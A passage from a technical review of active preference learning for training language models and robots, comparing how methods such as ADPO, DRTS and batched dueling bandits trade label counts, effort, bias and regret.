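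The more useful comparison is with DPO stopped early, which is the standard run after its first 35,700 labels, in the order they came. It scores only 0.06 below the full run across all six tests and slightly above it across the other five. A developer could therefore have used 42% fewer labels, with almost no loss on these tests, by stopping sooner without any query rule.

Ji and colleagues also ran ADPO without pseudo-labels, so training used only the pairs whose labels were queried. This isolates the benefit of choosing which pairs to label. With 38,000 to 43,000 queries, the average scores were between 58.44 and 58.50, all below the 58.60 that DPO reached when stopped early with fewer labels. The selection rule alone therefore brought no measurable benefit. ADPO's higher average depended on the pseudo-labels, which raised its TruthfulQA score.

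These differences are small, and Ji and colleagues give a single score for each setting, without error bars. They attribute ADPO's weaker results on some tests to unstable training and possible overfitting. The count of 32,000 queries also excludes those used to search for a good threshold. The four settings of Γ together used at least 43,000 different labels, because the last one alone used that many.

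### Stored labels and final quality

A language model probably produced the labels that Ji and colleagues call human. They attribute the dataset to UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and say that developers had used it to train Zephyr. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, link Zephyr to datasets such as UltraFeedback, in which several language models write replies and a judge scores them. The title of the paper that introduced UltraFeedback calls its labels "AI feedback". The dataset's link to Zephyr and its similarity in size to UltraFeedback suggest that Ji and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback with two replies per prompt, though they do not say so.

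When ADPO made a query during the experiment, the program revealed the label already stored with that pair instead of asking an annotator for a new one. This is a reasonable way to estimate how many labels a method would need and to compare methods on identical data. But the answers came instantly, and the simulation could not show whether people would find the selected pairs harder to judge.

The experiment did not measure regret either. Other models had written the replies in the dataset, and no user saw replies from Zephyr while it was learning. Ji and colleagues measured the quality of the final model for a given number of labels. Like Neural-ADB's guarantee, this measure suits training before release but leaves out the reward lost during learning. The six tests also measure quality only indirectly, because none of them records which model's replies people prefer.

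### Asking about undecided pairs

APPO's query rule depends on the uncertainty around an estimated lead, and ADPO's depends on the size of the lead. Zhao and Jun (2026) combine the two in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They start with a fixed set of prompts, each with two replies, and assume that the lead of one reply over the other is linear in d known features. The learner must identify the better reply in every pair with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as possible. Their *label complexity* is the query complexity Q of this task.

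Their practical algorithm always asks about the pair with the most *remaining uncertainty*, which is

width of the uncertainty − size of the estimated lead

If this is negative, the plausible range for the lead does not include zero, and the learner already knows which reply is better. Three invented pairs show how the rules differ:

| Pair | Estimated lead | Uncertainty | Remaining uncertainty |
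|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | ±1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | ±0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | ±0.2 | 0.1 |

A learner that selects pairs only by greatest uncertainty queries pair A, although the answer is already settled. A learner that selects only by smallest lead queries pair C. Zhao and Jun's algorithm queries pair B, where the lead could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.1.

Zhao and Jun prove that their algorithm can save many labels. Suppose there are d pairs of replies, and an answer about one pair doesn't help with the others. The better reply leads by 1 in every pair except one, where it leads by ε. A learner guided only by uncertainty keeps querying every pair until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's algorithm drops the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the first learner needs 10,000 labels and Zhao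 and Jun's needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A second algorithm, which they analyse for general problems, plans what share of its queries to give each pair. It aims for the shares λ that achieve

ρ* = min over λ, max over pairs z, of zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (lead of z)²

Here z is the feature vector of a pair. The matrix H(λ) sums the information from each pair, weighted by the pair's share of the queries and by the slope of the link function at its true lead. After Q queries, the squared uncertainty about a pair's lead is roughly zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z divided by Q. The learner can determine the lead's sign once this uncertainty is smaller than the squared lead, so it needs about ρ* queries. Because the true leads are unknown, the learner works in rounds, planning each one from its latest estimates and dropping pairs once it has determined their signs.

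Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels is at most of order ρ* plus further terms, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a lower bound for every method with the same guarantee. The main term is close to that lower bound when the leads are modest. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it can be 19 times the lower bound if leads reach 5 and about 2,750 times if they reach 10, because the logistic curve flattens at its ends.

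The further terms can be far larger than the main one. Before the first planned round, the learner needs a warm-up to get a rough estimate. For 100 pairs, 15 features, leads of up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the published formula requires more than six million warm-up labels. Zhao and Jun used 75 warm-up labels when they simulated a problem of this size. At the end, the algorithm must also repeat all the queries from its planned rounds, because the proof's confidence interval is valid only if earlier answers don't influence which pairs the learner asks about.

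Zhao and Jun's objective does not account for regret, so a wrong answer about two nearly equal replies counts as much as one about a good reply and a terrible one. If one reply is better by 0.01 and no other pair gives information about that difference, determining which is better takes on the order of 40,000 labels, and a mistake would lose only 0.01 each time the model chose between the two. Zhao and Jun defend the objective by arguing that a reward model should rank all the replies, since one that finds the best of three may still confuse the other two. That is a good reason when the reward model will guide further training, but a learner with this objective will use most of its queries on pairs where errors do the least harm.

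The experiments used Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Gemma 2, a small language model that was left unchanged, converted each reply into features, and only a linear reward model on top was trained. The learner requested stored labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the paper's practical algorithm predicted preferences in unseen pairs more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. The method designed to cover all the features evenly did well early but then improved little, while the method based on the smallest lead started slowly and nearly caught up.

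Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to choose the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, preferred the choices made with their algorithm at all three label budgets, but some of the differences were within the margin of error. They did not use the reward models to train a language model, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

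### Active selection against random selection

Melikidze and colleagues did train language models on the pairs that different selection methods chose. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 models wrote replies, a selection method chose two, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers used the resulting pairs to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters by DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

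| How the method chooses two replies | Replies judged per prompt | Gain on four tests after DPO | Gain on the reward-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| DTS, for low regret | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB, for low regret | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| InfoMax, the most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS, one likely good and one likely bad | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB, the largest plausible lead | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
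| DeltaQwen, a large and a small model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues propose two methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, for finding pairs in which one reply is much better than the other. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones. The reduction in pairs was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. After DPO, more than four-fifths of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from two of the four tests, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA.

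The two dueling-bandit methods designed for low regret did worse than random selection. They found good replies but then paired them with each other. A label comparing two nearly equal replies is almost random, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model it favours the better reply 88% of the time when their rewards differ by 2. DPO learns from the contrast within each pair, so it gains little from pairs of equally good replies. This is direct evidence that an algorithm can keep regret low while it collects preferences and still produce a poor dataset. DRTS would have high regret in a service that shows both replies to users, because one of the two would usually be bad.

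This result seems to contradict Zhao and Jun, who favour undecided pairs, but the two studies have different goals. Zhao and Jun want the correct order for every pair and can combine many answers about related pairs to settle a close one. Melikidze and colleagues want a language model to improve from one label per prompt. Even in their study, the best kind of pair depended on the training method. Random selection and DTS did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO itself, though only with large datasets.

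DeltaQwen had the highest score after DPO and used no queries (Q = 0). It pairs a reply from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and assumes that the larger model's reply is better, which is usually true for everyday tasks. The method did far worse than random selection for reward models and lost much of its advantage with IPO and SimPO. It also would not help in a specialised field where neither model is reliable. Still, any claim that active selection saves labels should include a comparison with methods that need no labels.

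The savings are simulated, as in Ji and colleagues' experiment. To compare so many methods, Melikidze and colleagues had every model answer every prompt and the judge score all of the roughly 1.8 million replies in advance. They recommend their method when labels are the main expense and note that generating the replies takes a lot of computing.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection. They used *online* DPO, in which the model being trained writes new replies throughout training and judge models label them. Their active method first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then picks the pairs of replies to those prompts with the largest difference in implied reward. ADPO would label such pairs itself, so this study does not test ADPO's rule.

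The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters and measured how often judges preferred each trained model's replies to those of its starting version. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won 85% of the time after random selection and 66% after active selection. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 86% and 79%. With Skywork, a strong reward model, judging instead, the two methods' win rates were much closer. Active selection also took about 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

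Both studies favour pairs with large predicted differences, yet they reach opposite conclusions. One likely reason is that their replies come from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues select from replies by 30 models of very different quality, so a large predicted difference often reflects a real one. Oh and colleagues select from several replies by the same model, which may all be about equally good. They argue that these replies already suit training so well that a random pair works nearly as well as a chosen one.

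Active selection did help when training was fragile. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a weak judge, its scores on tests of general ability fell by an average of 12 percentage points with random selection, but by less than half a point with active selection. The random-selection runs varied widely, and only some of them collapsed. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make training more stable without making it more efficient. They tried only one selection rule, with three runs per setting, and did not test models with 70 billion parameters or more.

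Their study also shows that a measure of final quality can be misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B's replies initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled replies were empty. The judge that had supplied the training labels still preferred these to the original model's replies more than 70% of the time, so a graph of win rate against the number of labels would have shown the run as a success.

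*ActiveDPO* (2025) reports better results than other selection methods for the same number of labels, across several models and datasets. It chooses pairs based on how each would change the model's parameters, which requires calculating and storing a gradient for every candidate pair. A count of queries does not include this computation and storage, or the 20-fold increase in time per cycle that Oh and colleagues measured.

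### Regret while a model explores

Other work on online training measures regret, but its algorithms make a query in every round. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) show that an algorithm can keep making queries while learning almost nothing useful. They study VPO, an earlier algorithm that favours replies whose rewards are uncertain and draws both replies in each comparison from its current policy.

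In their example, one reply has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. VPO measures its uncertainty mainly relative to the good reply. If it does not draw that reply at the start, the two poor ones look promising because their difference from the good one is still unknown. VPO then keeps drawing them and comparing them with each other, which does not resolve that uncertainty.

Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, VPO then loses at least half a unit of KL-penalized reward per round for about e^(ηr)/2 rounds, where r is the largest possible reward. With r = 1 and 1/η = 0.02, a penalty weight they cite from InstructGPT, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. Each of those rounds uses a preference query, so both regret and Q grow in proportion to T.

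Li and Yan draw one reply from the current policy and one from the previous policy, as Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI does for whole episodes. Both replies therefore improve as the model does, and comparing them targets the differences the learner is most uncertain about. Always comparing the new policy with a poor reference model would soon make the outcomes predictable, as happens with P2R's fixed reference trajectory.

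The regret of Li and Yan's algorithm grows as T^((1+b)/(2+b)), where b = 1/η is the penalty weight. This rate is close to √T when b = 0.02 and equals T^(2/3) when b = 1. Unlike Wu and colleagues' ln T bound for greedy sampling, this bound has no factor of e^η, which is enormous when the penalty is weak. Li and Yan's proof covers only a fixed set of replies with no prompts. Their algorithm has no rule for skipping a query, so it queries in every round (Q = T) however much the model has already learned.

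## Comparisons that differ in price, difficulty and reliability

Query complexity measures human effort only if all comparisons take about the same effort, and it measures what the learner gains only if all answers are about equally useful. Suppose one learner requests 10,000 comparisons that take a minute each, and another requests 6,000 that take two minutes each. The second learner's query complexity is 40% lower, but its annotators work for 200 hours, compared with about 167 for the first. It would save time only if its comparisons took less than 1 minute 40 seconds on average.

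The slower comparisons could still be worthwhile if their answers were better. If the 6,000 answers reduce regret as much as the 10,000, each is worth about 1.67 ordinary answers but takes twice as long. In 10,000 minutes, the second learner could make 5,000 comparisons, worth about 8,300 ordinary ones. On the curve R = T/√Q, its regret would be about 10% higher than the first learner's.

Query rules make such differences likely because they change which questions people see. AURORA and ADPO skip pairs in which one option already seems clearly better, so annotators judge the closer pairs.

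### Questions that differ in difficulty

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give each question its own cost. Their robots ask a user to compare trajectories and learn how much weight the user puts on features such as speed or distance from other cars. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and measures the value of a question in bits:

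information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's own uncertainty when choosing

Suppose a self-driving car is learning how fast its passenger likes to merge. If it offers a choice between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, it can't predict the answer, but the passenger can't tell the two speeds apart either. The car's uncertainty about the answer and the passenger's own uncertainty are both close to one bit, so the difference between them, which is the information gained, is almost zero. A choice between two clearly different speeds can provide up to one bit.

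Measured this way, queries differ greatly in how much information they provide. If the learner considers two options equally likely to be better, and people pick the better one 60% of the time, an answer carries 0.029 bits. At 52.5%, the figure for the medium and long recipes on a desktop, it carries 0.0018 bits. An answer from someone who is never wrong carries 1 bit, more than 500 times as much. Near a tie, the information shrinks as the square of the margin above 50%, which is why close pairs need so many comparisons.

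The robot picks the question with the highest information minus cost, and it stops when this difference is negative for every question. Bıyık and colleagues claim that this stopping rule is optimal. Their proof works for any list of questions fixed in advance, because later answers partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. However, a robot that decides after each answer whether to continue can do better.

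Suppose the robot has only one question, which it can repeat, is 90% sure of the user's preference, and users answer correctly 90% of the time. An answer gives 0.21 bits on average, so the rule stops if asking costs 0.22 bits. But the answer has an 18% chance of contradicting the robot's belief and leaving it at 50%, and a second answer would then give 0.53 bits on average. Asking once, and again only after a contradiction, gains about 0.05 bits more than it costs on average. The one-step calculation for paid bandits has the same fault.

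The tests of the stopping rule estimated the effort of answering each question with a formula instead of measuring it. The estimate was low if the question's two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, which might make it easier to interpret. With the estimates tuned on 100 simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best point for 100 others. A separate study with real people compared ways to choose questions, with 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot arm. They rated questions chosen for information as easier than those from an older method. The older method chooses questions only by how unpredictable their answers are, so no question can score higher than one that compares a trajectory with itself.

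Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by how much a mistake would matter. For pairs of weight sets that fit the answers so far, their learner finds the best path under each set and calculates how badly that path does under the other. It asks about the pair of paths with the largest combined shortfall, after allowing for how probable each set of weights is. Their "regret" is a ratio between the costs of two paths, not the reward lost during learning.

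In a simulated driving task, users gave the correct answer with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for questions chosen by information. The figures were 0.96 and 0.92 with more driving features, and both were 0.99 for a robot crossing a building with restricted areas. If every answer had the average probability of being correct and the learner initially considered both answers equally likely, an answer would carry 0.67 bits at a probability of 0.94 and 0.37 bits at 0.84.

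The extra accuracy didn't always help. In the basic driving task, the two methods found about equally good paths after ten questions. In the building, the new method had found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while the information method's average path still had a cost about 15% too high after eight. Wilde and colleagues used only simulated users, who were programmed to answer more accurately when two paths differ more in cost, and their method seeks out such pairs. They did not measure how long a person would need to answer.

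When questions differ in effort, the natural replacement for Q is a weighted count:

W = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + … + w_T·Z_T

Here w_t is the time that a query in round t takes. If every query takes between one and two minutes, W lies between Q and 2Q, so Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound still applies and the powers of T in the trade-off with regret stay the same.

The curve also suggests how to divide queries among unrelated situations. Minimising T/√n + c·w·n for each situation gives a number of queries n proportional to w^(−2/3). If two situations are equally common but comparisons in one take twice as long, the slower one should get 63% as many queries as the other, and its regret will be 26% higher. This assumes that slow and quick answers are equally informative. Schur and colleagues have proved bounds for charges that differ between arms, but their learner is charged for observing rewards,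 not preferences. Neither of the two robot papers bounds the reward lost while learning.

### Waiting for answers

People also spend time waiting between questions. In an earlier user study by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot took about 45 seconds to compute each question, so a session of 15 questions included about 11 minutes of waiting, which several participants complained about.

The learner may also have to wait for annotators to answer. If it needs each answer before choosing the next question, 10,000 one-minute comparisons take 167 hours, however many annotators are available. If it asks in 14 batches of about 715, 100 annotators can finish each batch in eight minutes and the whole job in under two hours. The number of queries and the total working time are the same in both cases.

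*Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) studies how much regret increases when a learner must choose all the comparisons in a batch before seeing any of the answers. With m batches over T rounds, the paper's upper and lower bounds on regret both contain the factor T^(1/m). For a million rounds, this factor is 1,000 with two batches, 100 with three, 10 with six and about 2.7 with 14. With one batch, it is a million, because the learner never gets to use an answer.

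*An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) proves that about log T batches are enough for regret to nearly match the best bounds for a learner that sees every answer immediately. The proof assumes that one option beats each of the others more than half the time. On several real datasets, the paper's algorithm did almost as well as fully sequential algorithms.

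Schlaginhaufen and colleagues obtain a similar result for tasks with many steps. LRPO-OD ends a batch when its measure of information has grown by a factor of 1 + C, and the number of batches is at most

(d / ln(1 + C)) · ln(1 + T·ℓ²/(λd))

where d is the number of features, ℓ is the largest possible length of a trajectory's feature vector and λ is a fixed parameter slightly above 1. With d = 10, ℓ = 10, C = 1 and a million rounds, that is about 230 batches. Raising C to 3 halves the number of batches and increases the regret bound by about 41%. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe that theirs is the first method to allow parallel queries in online preference-based reinforcement learning, even for dueling bandits, but *Batched Dueling Bandits* had allowed them three years earlier.

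A developer who cares about delay needs to count both queries and batches. The two 2022 papers relate regret to batches, but their learners make a comparison in every round, so Q = T. LRPO-OD's guarantee covers batches and regret, but not queries.

The earlier formulas cover the extreme case of a single batch. The learner then can't stop early, so its worst-case regret is about Q + T/√Q instead of T/√Q.

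### Labels from several sources

Language models can also label comparisons, usually at a lower price than people but with errors of their own. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that gets a label from each of M sources in every episode. Each label compares the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. A source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal judge's, and these differences add up to at most ω over the run. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of how much less likely the ideal judge is to prefer the learner's trajectory to the reference trajectory than to prefer the best policy's.

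If the learner already knows where its actions lead, regret is at most of order

√(T/M) + ω

apart from logarithms and the number of features. No algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms. The learner collects Q = MT labels, so √(T/M) is equal to T/√Q. The familiar curve therefore continues past one query per round. Over a million rounds, going from one label per pair to four reduces the first term from 1,000 to 500.

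Extra labels do not correct for ω. Suppose there are two actions, and the ideal judge prefers the better one to the reference 51% of the time and the worse one 50% of the time. If every source answers 50–50 in both cases, each is off by at most one percentage point, yet the labels give no information about which action is better. A learner that guesses incurs an average regret of about 5,000 over a million rounds, whether it has one source or a thousand. On the curve, 40,000 unbiased labels would be enough for that level of regret.

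Ignoring the bias can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues prove that a standard method that treats all labels as unbiased can have regret of order ω√T. With ω = 32 and a million episodes, that is 32,000, compared with about 530 under the bound for their own algorithm with four sources. Their algorithm gives less weight to answers about pairs on which the plausible reward functions still differ widely, because a biased answer could do the most harm there. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee may fail if the true bias exceeds that limit.

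Additional sources also help less when the learner has to learn where its actions lead. This adds a term of order √(H²d³T), which does not shrink as the number of sources, M, grows, because more opinions about a trajectory provide no information about the environment. With ten steps (H), ten features (d) and a million episodes (T), this term is about 316,000, while going from one source to four reduces the preference term, which includes a factor of d, from 10,000 to 5,000.

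In this setting, every source labels every pair and labels have no price, so a developer can't use the bound to decide whom to ask. Suppose a human label costs $1, a model's label costs 1 cent, and the developer has $10,000 for a run of a million rounds. The budget buys 10,000 human labels, for a regret of about 10,000 on the curve, or a million model labels, for a regret of about 1,000 plus the effect of bias. If the model is off by a constant amount in every round, its labels are the better purchase when that amount is below 0.9 percentage points. This calculation is rough. The prices are invented, and applying ω to selective queries goes beyond what Shi and colleagues prove.

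A single count would make the human option look a hundred times cheaper, although both options cost $10,000. Human and model comparisons need separate totals, preferably with an estimate of each source's bias. ADPO's pseudo-labels also need their own total, since they are free and their error is unknown.

People can also score single options instead of comparing them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, let the learner choose one option to score and one pair to compare in every round. Total regret is α times the regret from the scored options plus 1 − α times the regret from the compared pairs. When the best option is also the most useful one to compare against, each inferior option adds regret of at least order

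min( α/Δ_R, (1 − α)/Δ_D ) · ln T

where Δ_R is how far it trails in average score and Δ_D is how far the best option's win rate against it exceeds one half. The learner should therefore investigate each inferior option with whichever kind of feedback gives the smaller term. For an option that trails by 0.1 in score and 0.025 in win rate, scoring is better if α is below 0.8 and comparing is better if it is above.

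The algorithm DecoFusion achieves this rate. It explores with one kind of feedback while it uses the other to play the option that currently looks best. In one simulation with α = 0.5, its regret was about 41 times lower than that of ElimFusion, a simpler method that drops an option as soon as either kind of feedback rules it out. If α is 0 or 1, one kind of exploration adds nothing to the total, and DecoFusion's regret stays bounded however long it runs.

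The weight α applies to the regret from each kind of feedback, not to the number of scores or comparisons. Every round provides one score and one comparison, so every algorithm in this setting uses T of each over T rounds. The result shows which kind of feedback to explore with, but not how many scores a developer should buy in place of comparisons.

### Answers with more than two possibilities

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. Picking a favourite from four gives up to two bits, and ranking all four gives up to about 4.6, because there are 24 possible orders. A ranking of four options answers all six pairwise comparisons, but some of those answers follow from others, so counting it as six queries would overstate the information it gives. Counting it as one query would ignore the extra work of reading four options.

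Bıyık and colleagues define their questions for any number of trajectories but use pairs in their experiments. They also test a third answer, "about equal". In their model of the user, someone whose rewards for two trajectories differ by 2 picks the worse one 12% of the time when forced to choose. With the third answer, they pick the worse one 5% of the time and say "about equal" 22% of the time. In simulations, the extra answer reduced mistakes and improved learning, particularly with the older way of choosing questions.

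Demonstrations are another form of feedback that Q leaves out. A robot that saw one demonstration and then asked ten questions learned the user's weights about as well as a robot that, without a demonstration, asked 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with a robot arm. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 questions. The figures of 30 and 35 are hard to check, because the paper describes runs of only 25 questions. With the robot arm, three demonstrations were worse than one.

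Bits would let a developer add up pairs, rankings and "about equal" answers on one scale, and bits per minute would also account for effort. But neither converts to regret at a fixed rate. Different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so a question can yield many bits about a person's preferences and still do little to improve what the learner does. Wilde and colleagues tested this by taking estimates of a driver's preferences from one traffic situation and applying them in five others. The error in the chosen path in the first situation correlated at 0.92 with the error in the new ones, while the error in the estimated weights correlated at only 0.28.
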